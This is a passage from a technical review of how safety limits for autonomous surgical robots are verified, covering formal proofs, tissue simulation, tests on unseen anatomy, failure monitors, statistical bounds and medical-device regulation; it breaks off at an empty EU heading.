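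The final design multiplies the whole velocity by a factor between 0 and 1, using the smallest factor that any plane requires, so slowing the tool for one plane no longer turns it towards another. However, a tool pushed mostly along a plane but slightly into it now slows in both directions, and may stick where it would previously have slid. The proof covers any number of planes at any angles in three dimensions. It has 156,024 steps and 140 main cases, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it.

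The theorem places almost no restrictions on how the surgeon pushes, so it would also cover a learned policy that sent the robot the same kind of force command. As with a control barrier function, the guarantee comes from the controller, not from whoever commands it. But the model simplifies one of the controller's gains to a constant. It also contains no tissue, so the proof does not cover tearing.

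### Proofs about puncturing

Muradore, Bresolin and colleagues (2011) included the patient's tissue in the model. Their robot automatically pushes a needle into a patient, following a plan. In free motion, a controller makes the robot behave like a mass on a spring and damper. On contact, the model switches to a second mode, in which the tissue pushes back like a spring and a force controller limits the load. They wanted to verify, among other things, that the force stays below a maximum except during the puncture, and that the needle ends inside the target within a set time.

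Their worked example, which concerns the second kind of property, calculates how precisely the patient's position must be known. The surface may lie anywhere within δ of its expected position. After five seconds, the robot must be in contact, at the right angle and close to the right height. A reachability program called Ariadne calculates a set that contains every possible outcome. If the whole set meets the conditions, that δ is safe and the program tries a larger one. Otherwise it tries a smaller one, though the failed check doesn't prove that δ unsafe, because the set might be too wide and include failures that cannot occur. The search starts with a range of 0 to 0.06 (presumably metres) and repeatedly halves it. An engineer can compare the resulting tolerance with the accuracy of the scan.

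The group continued this work. *Verification of Robotic Surgery Tasks by Reachability Analysis* (Bresolin, Geretti and colleagues, 2014) compared different programs on the same puncturing task. *Formal verification of robotic surgery tasks by reachability analysis* (Bresolin, Geretti and colleagues, 2015) studied how control settings and measurement error affect safety. *Formal Verification of Medical CPS* (Bresolin, 2018) used Ariadne to study a medical robot's efficiency and effectiveness as well as its safety.

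The puncturing model is the most like the spring example of these, because it combines a controller, a contact and an elastic patient. But in its worked example, the tissue's position is uncertain, not its stiffness. A spring also cannot represent tissue that folds, slides or tears away from a hidden attachment.

### Adding deformable tissue or a learned policy

Needle steering requires a more realistic model of tissue, because the needle bends as it advances and the tissue moves with it. According to *Modeling ℝ³ Needle Steering in Uppaal* (2022), a model for such a proof has to represent everything about the needle and its surroundings that could threaten safety, yet stay simple enough for a program to verify. It also has to be precise even though a computer stores measurements in discrete steps. These requirements conflict, because each effect added for accuracy gives the program more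 states to examine.

*Model Checking of Automated Needle Steering*, a project page from Hamburg University of Technology, calls needle steering in soft tissue an open problem for both surgical robotics and formal verification. The problem is difficult because needle bending, friction, force and tissue deformation affect one another, and the tissue's structure is partly unknown. The project divides the problem into subproblems and bases much of its theory on timed automata, which describe continuous change with restricted equations.

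None of these projects needs a learned policy. The braking-car study by Akinwande and colleagues verified a learned controller in a closed loop with two physical quantities and no deformable object. Proofs that combine a learned policy with deforming tissue seem to be very rare, if any exist. A realistic first attempt might combine a small network that takes three or four measured quantities as input with a tissue model that has one uncertain stiffness. This would be only slightly more complex than the spring example.

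### Simulation in place of a proof

Most research groups test the closed loop in a simulator instead. Each run covers one starting state and one set of tissue properties. To show with 95% confidence that a policy exceeds its force limit in fewer than one run in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 runs without a violation. The result applies only to the mix of cases the engineer sampled and to tissue that behaves as the simulator predicts.

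*Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints* (September 2026) illustrates how hard it is to simulate realistic tissue. In its simulator, two robot arms work through 6 mm ports to grasp, lift and cut a rabbit's appendix, which was reconstructed along with the stomach and bowel from a depth camera's recording. One version runs a full episode, with the arms and camera images, at 0.007 times real speed. At that rate, a 30-second episode takes about 71 minutes, and 3,000 episodes would occupy a single process for nearly five months. Repeating the same run can also produce different results, which makes a rare violation hard to reproduce.

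The developers tested three ways of simulating a grasp. The first relied on friction between the jaws and the tissue. The other two attached a small cluster of points on the tissue directly to the jaws. In the rest-pose version, the software placed those points where they would have been on an undisturbed organ. In the live-pose version, it used their actual positions at the moment of grasping. Each method made 15 attempts to lift the appendix by 15 mm:

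| Grasp | Held the tissue | Simulation became unstable | Typical lift (mm) | Typical slip (mm) | Typical jump on grasping (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4.9 | 10.1 | Not applicable |
| Rest-pose attachment | 13 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 15.1 | 0.45 | 4.7 |
| Live-pose attachment | 13 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 15.2 | 0.32 | 0 |

The rest-pose jump grew when the robot dragged the tissue, released it and grasped it again. On the new grasp, the software pulled the displaced tissue back towards its stored position by up to 17.8 mm in a single step. Attaching the tissue at its live pose removed the jump.

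### What a bad grasp does to a force limit

These errors can make a policy look either more dangerous or safer than it is. If the tissue is modeled as a spring with a stiffness of 200 N/m and the force limit is 1 N, a jump of 17.8 mm adds 3.6 N at once, even if the policy closed the jaws gently. Constrained training would count this as a violation, and the policy could learn to avoid a second grasp even when the first has slipped and the surgery requires another.

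The friction grasp produces the opposite error. The jaws rise 15 mm but the tissue rises only 4.9 mm, which corresponds to a force of 0.98 N, just within the limit. If the tissue had stayed in the jaws, the force would have been about 3 N. The policy passes the force test because the simulated gripper drops the tissue. On a real robot with a better grip, the same movement could tear it.

Live-pose attachment avoids both problems but cannot represent slipping, tearing or the pressure of the jaws. A real flap may slip out of the gripper before the tension becomes dangerous, or it may tear, but the simulated flap stays attached however hard the robot pulls. Engineers also cannot use this grasp to test a limit on crushing.

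A bad attachment can also cause apparent failures elsewhere. In a version where the tissue could push back on the instrument, a displacement of about 22 mm from the stored position pushed the instrument 13 mm out of its port. A safety test would have recorded a serious accident caused entirely by the software.

Instability limits which tissues an engineer can test. When the developers lifted the appendix by 30 mm, all three attempts failed at stiffness settings of both 3 and 6 kilopascals (kPa). One of three failed at each of 12 and 24 kPa, and none failed at 48 kPa. An engineer who discards unstable runs therefore loses most of the evidence about soft tissue.

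The number of runs that pass also depends on the threshold chosen. The task required the cutter's blades to close below 0.15 on the simulator's scale, but only 5 of 522 demonstrations did so. When the developers rescored 576 policy runs with thresholds from 0.15 to 0.50, the number that passed ranged from 0 to 62, so they report the continuous measurements as well as the pass counts.

The simulator is still useful for checks that depend mainly on geometry. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) used it to choose a policy that removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits and kept the instruments within 0.84 mm of their ports. The choice was based on port safety and progress through the task, so the policy's success does not validate the simulated tissue forces.

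### Checking simulated forces against measurements

A simulator can match a video well and still calculate the wrong force, and the appendix simulator did not match the motion well. When it reproduced lifts that a surgeon had performed, the typical error in the position of points along the organ was 11.8 mm. Assuming that the appendix did not move at all gave an error of 14.2 mm, and assuming that all of it moved rigidly with the gripper gave 5.9 mm, half the simulator's error. Its developers suspect that the error came from attachments and supports that the camera could not see.

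Changing the simulated stiffness from 6 to 192 kPa barely altered that error. Another measure, the width of the lifted part of the appendix, agreed with the surgeon's lifts at every stiffness from 3 to 48 kPa. In a simple elastic model, the force needed for a given deformation is proportional to the stiffness, so simulations that agree equally well with the video could differ by a factor of 16 in force. The recording contained no force measurements to show which stiffness was correct, and the developers do not claim that the simulated tissue is biologically accurate.

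To check the simulated force, an engineer needs a robot with a force sensor to press and pull on real tissue at several depths and speeds. The engineer then repeats the movements in the simulator and compares the two forces throughout each movement. Some of the measurements can set the simulator's stiffness and damping, but the test has to use others, preferably from different specimens. The error must be small at the peak force as well as on average, because perforation depends on the peak.

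Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, use a stricter test based on reachability analysis. Every recorded force and position must lie inside the set that the model predicts for that moment. If one lies outside, the model must allow for more uncertainty. An optimisation program finds the model parameters and the smallest allowance for uncertainty with which the predicted sets enclose all the recordings. The allowance should be small because a model that allows almost any force would pass the test but could not be used to prove anything.

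They tried this with robot arms that struck a wooden board. They built the model from ten recordings, five with an impact speed of 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s. The model then enclosed every measurement at three intermediate speeds that had not been used to build it. It failed at 0.25 m/s because the impact tilted the robot's mounting, an effect the model did not include. Adding a single recording at 0.25 m/s produced a model that enclosed the measurements at that speed and at 0.225 m/s.

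Tissue would be a much harder test. The fitted stiffness of the contact with the board was about 36,000 N/m, over 70 times that of the stiff patch in the spring example, and a board responds nearly the same way every time. Tissue relaxes under load and differs between patients, so the model would need a wider allowance, which makes a force limit harder to prove. An engineer can deliberately strike a board too hard to record the extreme case, but must use specimens instead of patients to learn how tissue behaves near injury. If every recorded pull stops before the collagen becomes taut, the model can enclose all the recordings and still underestimate the force of a slightly longer pull.

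## Testing whether the limits hold in unfamiliar anatomy

A closed-loop proof covers only patients whose tissue falls within the ranges the engineer assumed, and a simulator covers only the anatomies built into it. A new patient may fall outside both. A tester therefore has to run the finished system on anatomy not used in training or tuning and count how often it breaks its limits. Most published tests instead count how often the robot finishes the task.

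### Which part of the constraint breaks

A constraint depends on a number at which the robot should stop, sensing that supplies the measured quantity, a model of what each movement will do, and often a map of the surroundings. Each kind of unfamiliar anatomy tends to break a different part:

| What is unfamiliar | Part that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Map | An artery takes an unusual course, so the no-go zone protects the wrong place |
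| Stiffness | Model | A 5 mm depth limit allows 2.5 N instead of 1 N |
| Hidden attachment | Model | One thin band carries a load that a broad attachment would have spread, and tears at a permitted force |
| Appearance | Sensing | A pale, fatty liver confuses the program that outlines organs in the camera image |
| Disease | Number | An inflamed wall tears at 0.6 N, under a limit of 1 N |
| Bleeding | Sensing, then map | Blood hides the landmarks that the robot uses to locate the artery |

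If the robot stays within its depth limit but presses too hard on stiff tissue, a separate force sensor detects the excess force. Damage to tissue weakened by disease is much harder to detect. If the diseased wall tears at 0.6 N, the robot can tear it without exceeding its 1 N limit, even though every sensor reads correctly. A tester who only counts limit violations would miss the tear, so someone also needs to inspect the tissue after tests on diseased anatomy.

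One patient can have several of these problems at once. Scarring from an earlier operation, for example, stiffens tissue, attaches it in new places and changes its colour. Most experiments vary one feature and hold the others fixed, so a result on "unseen anatomy" applies only to the feature that changed.

### Two unseen patients in a simulated thrombectomy

The clearest test of an RL policy on unseen patients comes from mechanical thrombectomy, in which a doctor threads devices through the arteries to remove a clot from the brain. Robertshaw and colleagues simulated the second stage of the procedure, which starts with a guide catheter already in the internal carotid artery in the neck. The policy had to steer a fine guidewire and catheter from there into the middle cerebral artery, where the clot usually lies.

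The researchers built 12 vessel models from patients' CT scans, trained the policy on ten and kept two for testing. During training, they randomly scaled the vessels by factors of 0.7 to 1.3. The policy received the two-dimensional positions of three points near the tip of each device, the target's position and its own previous action. It received no picture of the vessels, so it could detect that a device had entered the wrong branch only from how the tips moved.

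The reward included a penalty for force P at the guidewire's tip:

penalty = 0.01 × (P − 0.85) if P > 0.85 N, otherwise 0

This penalty is very weak. It is 0.0015 for a step at 1.0 N and only 0.0065 at 1.5 N, while the same reward subtracts 0.005 for every step and adds 1 for reaching the target. The policy therefore gains whenever pushing at 1.0 N for one step saves one step of time.

Robertshaw and colleagues tested four rewards on the two unseen patients. Two used the distance to the target, and the other two added a reward that a program had inferred from a robotics engineer's keyboard demonstrations.

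| Reward | Force penalty | Success | Mean time | Mean tip force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | No | 93% | 8.1 s | 0.29 N |
| Distance | Yes | 78% | 4.5 s | 0.24 N |
| Distance and demonstrations | No | 88% | 13.6 s | 0.27 N |
| Distance and demonstrations | Yes | 96% | 7.0 s | 0.24 N |

The best policy reached the target in 96% of attempts, almost the same rate as when it was trained and tested on a single patient. The policy trained with the simplest reward reached it in 93%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The penalty lowered the mean force by a small but statistically significant amount in both comparisons. But perforation depends on the peak force, and the force varied widely, with a standard deviation (0.35 N) larger than the mean.

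The maximum force was 1.0 N or less across all evaluations, including those of policies trained without a penalty, so it is not evidence that the penalty worked. Robertshaw and colleagues did not count the steps above 0.85 N. No policy exceeded the 1.5 N threshold, which traces back to needle punctures in rabbits, but a peak of 1.0 N would exceed the 0.70 N limit that the same group adopted in 2026.

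The two unseen patients were also a less demanding test than they might seem, because their carotid arteries were straighter on average than those in training. The study lists each artery's tortuosity, which is its length divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. The test patients' four carotids average 1.17, compared with 1.29 for the training patients, whose most winding carotid reached 1.60. The unfamiliar feature was width, as one test carotid had a radius of 5.8 mm, larger than any in training even after the random stretching. The result is therefore little evidence of how the policy would handle a patient with more twisted arteries than those it trained on.

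The way the researchers chose the final policies may also have inflated the results. They evaluated each policy every 250,000 training steps, in 80 episodes, and reported the version with the highest success rate. If these evaluations used the two test patients, as the description suggests, the final test was not fully independent, because the researchers had already used those patients to choose the policy. Reserving a third group of patients for the final test would remove this doubt.

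All the simulated vessel walls were rigid. Robertshaw and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the upper part of the carotid is rigid and the first part of the middle cerebral artery deforms little. As a result, though, the patients' vessels differed only in shape, and none were calcified or unusually fragile.

The policy would have no direct way to respond to such an artery because it does not sense force in use. If a new patient's artery pushes back twice as hard for the same movement of the tips, the policy receives the same inputs and takes the same next action. The simulator supplied force only for the training reward, so a hospital does not have to add a force sensor to the wire, but any tendency the policy has to limit force comes from training in ten rigid-walled models.

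### New loads, new materials and hidden attachments

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Intuition-guided Reinforcement Learning for Soft Tissue Manipulation with Unknown Constraints*, trained a policy to pull a point on a simulated liver to a target. Their method mixes two movements. One pulls the tissue straight towards the target, and the other comes from RL. The policy also chooses the weight α between them:

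a = α·a_RL + (1 − α)·a_direct

Far from an obstacle, α falls and the robot pulls directly. Near one, α rises and the learned movement takes over.

To make the task harder, the researchers placed a sphere in the path, applied disturbances that the policy's inputs did not include, or did both. They then tested each trained policy on 100 random targets within each of three distances of the original one, measured in the simulator's units:

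| Condition | Within 0.2 | Within 0.4 | Within 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, no disturbance | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Disturbance only | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Obstacle only | 100% | 96% | 81% |
| Obstacle and disturbance | 69% | 55% | 54% |

Each difficulty alone lowered the success rate by a limited amount, but together they cut it to between 54% and 69%. A tester who introduced new features one at a time would have missed this drop, which matters because real patients usually differ from the training set in more than one way.

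The experiment tests less than the paper's title suggests. The policy was given the positions of the obstacle and the liver's permanent attachments, so only the added disturbances were unknown. All the tests used the same liver. He et al. measured task success and the speed, length and smoothness of the path, but did not count overstretching or contact with the obstacle. Training included a rule that abandons an attempt when the tissue deforms too much, but the success rates do not show how many failures came from that rule and how many from dangerous movements. The policy was also faster than a human operator (162 time units against 544 without obstacles or disturbances), and viscoelastic tissue resists faster movement more strongly.

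Tests on physical material expose a controller to stiffness that nobody set in a simulation. Liu and colleagues built an adaptive controller that lifts a flap until the camera can see beneath it. They trained its network on simulated sheets, then used it on a sponge and on pig liver outside the body without retraining it, though they changed some of the controller's settings for the physical robot. Over 100 physical pulls of up to 10 cm, the network's average error in predicting the edge of the tissue stayed under 1 cm. The robot achieved the required exposure in nearly every attempt where it was physically feasible.

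The controller can correct errors in the predicted shape because it compares the predicted edge with the camera image after every movement. It has no similar way to correct the force limit, which relies on the network's estimate of force. The network bases that estimate on the flap's initial outline, the grasping point and the gripper's movement. None of these reveals stiffness, so the network would give the same estimate for a sponge and a liver of identical outline.

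A force sensor under the platform could have revealed this error. Liu and colleagues used it to compare grasping points and recorded the force at full exposure. They did not report how often the force exceeded a safe value before that point. Their method is adaptive control, not RL, but an RL policy with a force estimate learned in simulation would have the same weakness.

Hidden attachments need a different kind of test, because a camera may not show whether two organs are attached. In *CADeT*, Hu, Jones and Valdastri (2026) studied a robot that moves the pancreas indirectly by pulling the stomach in front of it. If the camera shows that the pancreas stays still, the two organs may be unattached, in which case the pull has no effect on the pancreas. They may also be attached while something behind the pancreas blocks it, in which case further pulling compresses the pancreas.

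The robot resolves the ambiguity with a small extra movement, or probe, of up to 5 mm. If nothing blocks the pancreas, the stomach should move as it did in earlier probes. If something does, the stomach should move less, and the researchers assume 40% of the normal distance. The program then updates its belief b in each explanation k by Bayes' rule:

new b(k) ∝ (probability of the observed movement if k is true) × old b(k)

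Suppose a 5 mm probing movement should shift the stomach by 5 mm normally and by 2 mm if there is a blockage, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 mm. If the camera records a shift of 2.5 mm, that is half a standard deviation from the value expected with a blockage and two and a half from the value expected without one, which makes a blockage about 20 times more likely. A probing movement of 0.5 mm would leave the odds almost unchanged, because the two expected shifts, 0.5 and 0.2 mm, differ by much less than the measurement error. For the same reason, watching the robot's ordinary movements fails to detect a blockage as the robot nears the end of a task and slows down.

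In simulation, the program without extra probes misclassified 92% of blocked cases as unattached. With well-chosen probes, it identified 49 of 50 blocked cases and all 100 others. With probes in random directions, it identified 90% of the blocked cases and needed more than twice as many probes. In 12 physical tests on artificial organs and pig tissue, it identified the condition every time.

These are measured error rates for recognising an attachment, which are rare in this field, but they are not violation rates. The controller has no limit on force or strain, and Hu and colleagues state that it offers no formal guarantee of tissue safety. Probing is also a risk, because in tissue with a stiffness of 200 N/m, a 5 mm probe adds 1 N, the entire limit used in the earlier examples. The method learns the stomach's normal response from its first ten probes, and the researchers made sure that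 nothing was blocking the pancreas during those probes. If a patient's pancreas were blocked from the start, the method would learn the blocked response as normal.

SRT-H, the imitation-learning system that clipped and cut during gallbladder removal, succeeded on all eight pig specimens. It has a planner that issues instructions in words and a second network that turns them into movements. Shahid and colleagues report a 33% success rate for a version without this division. The eight specimens varied in shape and attachment, so this was a broader physical test than repeated runs on one model. Their review reports task success but gives no count of excessive force or damaged tissue. The specimens also had no blood supply, so the test could not include bleeding, and the mechanics of tissue change after death.

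### From the simulator to the physical robot

A policy trained in simulation encounters unfamiliar conditions as soon as it controls a physical robot, even if the anatomy stays the same. Shahid and colleagues identified seven studies that paired simulated with physical results, covering tissue retraction, guidewire navigation and cutting. Success rates on the physical robot ranged from 10 percentage points above the simulated rate to 50 points below it.

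There is less evidence for the range than one would expect from seven studies, because the review's table of paired results gives success rates both in simulation and on the robot for only two of them. In tissue retraction, success fell from 100% in simulation to 50% on the robot. In guidewire navigation, it rose from 90% to 100%, and the mean position error fell from 3.53 to 2.92 mm. The table has no simulated success rate for a third study, in which a robot moved a point inside soft tissue, but another table in the review gives its results as about 100% in simulation and 73% on the robot.

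Shahid and colleagues suggest that randomly varying the simulator's conditions during training narrows the gap. They point to a study of rope and suture cutting, where a policy trained this way succeeded in 90–97.5% of physical attempts. The retraction study instead used a network that translates between simulated and real camera images, which addresses appearance but not tissue mechanics. Rope is also much easier to simulate than a flap of tissue, so comparing the two studies cannot show how much of the difference in results came from the training.

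These gaps are differences in success rate, which don't show whether a policy became less safe. A retraction policy that succeeds half as often on the robot may fail by dropping the flap, which does little harm, or by tearing it. The guidewire policy could have reached its target more often in reality while pressing harder on the wall. To find out, researchers would have to record violations of the same limit in both settings and report them side by side.

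### How many patients without a violation?

Suppose that a group does count violations on new patients and finds none. Let p be the share of all patients in whom the robot would break a limit at least once. If the tested patients are independent of one another and representative of those the robot will treat, the chance of seeing no violations in n patients is

P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

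p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any larger p would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time.

| Patients tested, none with a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The thrombectomy policy never exceeded 1.5 N in its two unseen patients, but that result alone is compatible with a policy that exceeds 1.5 N in three out of four patients. Knowledge of the vessels and devices makes such a high rate unlikely, but the test did not rule it out. SRT-H's eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. They do not bound the rate of violations, which the review does not report.

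The bound should be calculated from the number of patients, not episodes, because forty attempts in one patient all involve the same bends and the same wall. Eighty episodes without a violation would lower the bound to 3.7% only if each were a fresh draw from the population. If one patient in four has an anatomy in which the robot always breaks its limit, a test on two patients has a 56% chance (0.75²) of missing the problem, however many attempts it includes.

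Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size:

n_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of patients, m the number of attempts in each, and ρ the correlation between attempts in the same patient. With two patients, 40 attempts in each and ρ = 0.5, the 80 attempts provide about as much information as four independent ones. The same reasoning applies to the ten physical dVRK trials of a safety filter, which shared one laboratory set-up, and to the 2023 colonoscopy study, which used four model colons and so tested only four anatomies, however often the capsule passed through them. Stretching ten patients' vessels into hundreds of variants helps training, but the variants still come from only ten patients.

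It is harder to notice when the cases are not representative. Suppose a trial excludes anyone with scarring from earlier surgery, and such patients make up 20% of those the robot will eventually treat. After 59 cases without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 5%, but only for the other 80% of patients. If the robot broke its limit in every scarred patient, the overall rate could be as high as 0.8 × 5% + 20%, or 24%. To show a rate below 5% among scarred patients, the trial would need 59 of them without a violation, which would take about 295 patients in total if it enrolled everyone who came.

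Researchers can still reach a bound of 5% after one violation, but they need 93 patients instead of 59 and must have planned for this in advance. If they retrain the policy on the patient in whom it failed, they have to restart the count at zero, because the retrained policy is a different system.

Few groups could test 299 patients before the robot has treated anyone. Animal and specimen tests can add to the sample, but pigs bred for slaughter are young and healthy, so even a large series of them would provide little evidence about an inflamed gallbladder in an 80-year-old patient.

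### Recognising an unfamiliar case

Since no test set will contain every patient, a robot also needs a way to detect when a case is unlike those in its training data and return control to the surgeon. A common method is to train several copies of the policy separately and check whether their outputs disagree.

Empleo and colleagues built their suturing monitor this way. At each prediction, each copy generates a short sequence of movements, and the program uses the largest variance or covariance among these sequences as its measure of uncertainty. It compares this value with the values from familiar runs and raises a warning if the difference is significant at the 5% level. Such a threshold can produce many false alarms over a run. If 5% of checks gave a false alarm and the checks were independent, 64% of ordinary runs would contain at least one within 20 checks.

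Simulated tests of the monitor covered a dropped needle (12 runs), a badly placed camera (8), a suturing pad that moved during the approach (9) and a pad that moved after the needle had gone in (27). The monitor responded strongly to the badly placed camera. It often did not respond when the pad moved during the approach, which was reasonable because the new positions resembled ones in the training data. It detected the dropped needle after a 22-step delay, possibly because the gripper and the pad already hid most of the needle from the camera.

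These tests can't give a miss rate because, at each step, the researchers applied the detector only to the highest uncertainty among all the runs of a scenario. A warning therefore shows that at least one of the 12 runs looked abnormal, but the other 11 might have gone unnoticed. Shahid and colleagues overstate the study's results when they credit it with near-zero violations in unfamiliar conditions, because its barrier function never ran live.

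*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a physical dVRK handling soft tissue. It compared a set of separately trained networks with a method that needs less computation, which runs one network repeatedly while switching off random parts of it. The separate networks gave better warning of failure. The robot requested human help when uncertainty was high and otherwise continued alone, and the approach also worked on new types of tissue and on a task with two arms. The paper reports a 47.5% improvement over the previous best method when moving from simulation to the robot. That figure measures task performance, not the share of dangerous cases that the monitor misses. A monitor trained to predict task failure may also give no warning when the robot completes the task but tears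 tissue.

Hu and colleagues missed one blocked pancreas in 50 simulated trials, which is the closest measured miss rate to what an assessor would want. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be as high as 9%. The measured rate also applies to only one known kind of surprise, which the researchers had modeled in advance.

A monitor needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a low miss rate, because false alarms affect how surgeons respond. Suppose that 5% of patients have anatomy unfamiliar to the robot, and that a monitor misses 10% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 45 of the 50 with unfamiliar anatomy, but also 95 of the other 950. About two in three warnings are then false, and a surgeon who has learned this may be slow to act on the real ones.

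Disagreement between copies also detects some kinds of unfamiliar anatomy better than others. Blood, smoke and odd camera angles change the image, so the copies can disagree. A stiff patch or a hidden attachment may leave the image unchanged. The flap then looks familiar, and all the copies agree on the wrong pull with high confidence. For stiffness, a better monitor would compare the measured force with the force the model predicts. If pressing 2 mm should produce 0.4 N and the sensor reads 1 N, the tissue is unfamiliar even if it looks normal. The robot may have to probe the tissue to find hidden attachments.

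These monitors must all respond before the tissue reaches its limit. If the tissue has a stiffness of 500 N/m, a gripper moving at only 2 mm per second reaches a 1 N limit in one second. Testers should therefore time the handover from the first abnormal contact to the surgeon's first corrective movement, and count every violation in between.

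## What approval for use on patients would require

Before approving a surgical robot, a regulator has to judge whether its benefits to patients outweigh its risks. For this judgment, the manufacturer has to do more than count force violations. It also has to estimate how many violations would injure a patient, how severe the injuries would be, and how many injuries would occur without a violation. Manufacturers set out this reasoning in a risk file, the records required by ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices.

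### One row of a risk file

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In its terms, a tissue tear is a harm, and the excessive tension that causes it is a hazard. The manufacturer lists the foreseeable hazards, estimates each risk and compares it with criteria chosen beforehand. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer adds a control and checks that it is in place, that it works and that it creates no new hazard. The manufacturer must also judge all the remaining risks together and keep collecting information after the device goes on sale.

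Take the earlier example of a robot that moves at 10 mm per second, halts after 50 milliseconds and measures force to within 0.1 N. In tissue with a stiffness of 500 N/m, it has to react at 0.65 N to keep the tension within 1 N. If the engineers wrongly assume 200 N/m, they will set the safety filter to react at 0.8 N. With the sensor error and the rise while the robot halts, the tension can then reach 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 1.15 N. With the setting corrected, the row in the risk file might look like this:

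| Entry | Retraction example | What an assessor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Tear in the kidney's surface, with bleeding | How often such a tear needs repair or transfusion |
| Hazard | Tension above 1 N | Which tissue the 1 N figure comes from, and whether it was diseased |
| Cause | The engineers underestimated the stiffness | Stiffness measurements from patients like those the robot will treat |
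| Control | The filter reacts at 0.65 N | Whether the policy can bypass the filter |
| Evidence that the control works | Full-speed pulls on specimens of up to 500 N/m peak at 1 N or less | Whether a separate sensor recorded the peaks, with the longest delay and the final policy |
| Remaining risk | Tissue stiffer than 500 N/m, or weak enough to tear below 1 N | How common each condition is |

The remaining risk also needs a number. The probability of a tear from this cause is

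P(tear) = P₁ × P₂

where P₁ is the chance that the tension passes 1 N during an operation and P₂ is the chance that such an overload tears the tissue. If the tension stayed within 1 N in 299 representative patients, the 95% upper bound on P₁ is 1%. If one overload in five causes a tear, the risk is then at most 0.2%, or two tears per 1,000 operations. P₂ is harder to support with evidence, because researchers cannot overload patients' tissue to see how often it tears. A cautious assessor might therefore set P₂ to 1, which raises the bound to 1%.

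ISO 14971 does not set an acceptable probability of harm, so the manufacturer could compare the robot with surgeons who perform the same retraction. The comparison must include tears below the 1 N limit, which the 0.2% bound on violations does not cover. Suppose surgeons tear the kidney's surface in 0.5% of operations, inflammation leaves 2% of patients with tissue that tears at 0.6 N, and the robot reaches this tension in half of them. The robot would then tear weak tissue in 1% of operations without violating the limit, which is five times the bound and twice the surgeons' rate. Weak tissue therefore needs its own row and its own control, such as a lower force limit or the exclusion of inflamed patients. The filter also needs a row, because if it freezes the gripper, the patient's breathing can overload the tissue.

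### Software standards and a retrained policy

Under IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining medical software, engineers write requirements, divide the program into parts, test the parts and trace each risk control from its requirement to its test. In the 2006 standard, as amended in 2015, class C is the strictest of three classes and covers software that could contribute to death or serious injury. The classification assumes that the software will fail, so a low failure rate in simulation cannot justify a lower class, though a safeguard outside the software, such as a mechanical clutch that slips at a set force, can.

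A force filter fits this process well because an engineer can trace a requirement such as "react at 0.65 N" to particular lines of code and test it separately. A neural network has no identifiable group of weights that makes it pull gently on stiff tissue, so engineers have to test its behaviour as a whole. This is a good reason to put the constraint in a separate filter, even if the policy has already been trained to satisfy it.

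IEC 80601-2-77 covers robotically assisted surgical equipment and supplements IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment. It concerns basic safety and *essential performance*, which means the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. Moving the instrument as the surgeon directs is one such function in a remote-controlled robot. For a robot that retracts tissue autonomously, another would plausibly be keeping the tension on the tissue within a limit, which the manufacturer would have to establish for each tissue.

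Retraining can change every weight in the network, so a formal proof about the old network does not cover the new one, and the count of patients treated without a violation restarts from zero. The filter's code may stay the same, but its safety margin may no longer be large enough, because its model error can change with the policy, as it did in the *SSP* experiments. A policy that kept learning during operations would be even harder to assess, because it would never have a final version to test.

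### The US position

The FDA has three main routes to market. Under 510(k), a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. De Novo is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for high-risk devices. Lee and colleagues found that 44 of the 49 surgical robots in their review came through 510(k) and five through De Novo. Only 19 had accompanying clinical test data, including all three at Level 3.

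The maker of a robot that chooses its own movements during retraction would have difficulty claiming that it is equivalent to a da Vinci, so the De Novo or premarket approval route seems more likely. Lee and colleagues also warn of "predicate creep", in which each new device differs a little from its predicate until the latest is far more complex than the first. They mention speculation that robots at Levels 4 and 5 may need premarket approval, which could increase confidence in their safety but would take small companies time and money.

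FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes how a manufacturer can seek the agency's agreement to planned updates in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effect they may have. The FDA reviews it with the original submission. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, explains that a change outside the plan, or one that fails its acceptance criteria, needs a new submission.

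A plan for the retraction robot might allow retraining on more simulated flaps but leave the filter, the force limit and the type of tissue unchanged. Moving from fat to bowel would therefore fall outside the plan. The plan could require the retrained policy to stay within 1 N on every pull in a set of physical specimens that includes stiff and scarred ones. A limit on the average force would be too weak. The manufacturer should also test each update on new specimens, or it may select policies that happen to do well on the old ones.

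In January 2025 the FDA also issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, report the device's performance in relevant groups of patients, and plan how they will monitor it after release. For surgical robots, these groups would include patients with scarring from earlier operations.

The FDA accepts simulation as evidence, but its 2023 guidance on computational modelling calls for more validation when a decision depends more heavily on the model or when a wrong decision would be more serious. The guidance covers physics-based models, so it would apply to a tissue simulator but not to the learned policy. A simulator used only for training needs less validation if physical tests provide the safety evidence. If a manufacturer used the simulator to show that the robot will not tear tissue, the simulated forces would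 have to match measurements near the point of injury.

### The EU position

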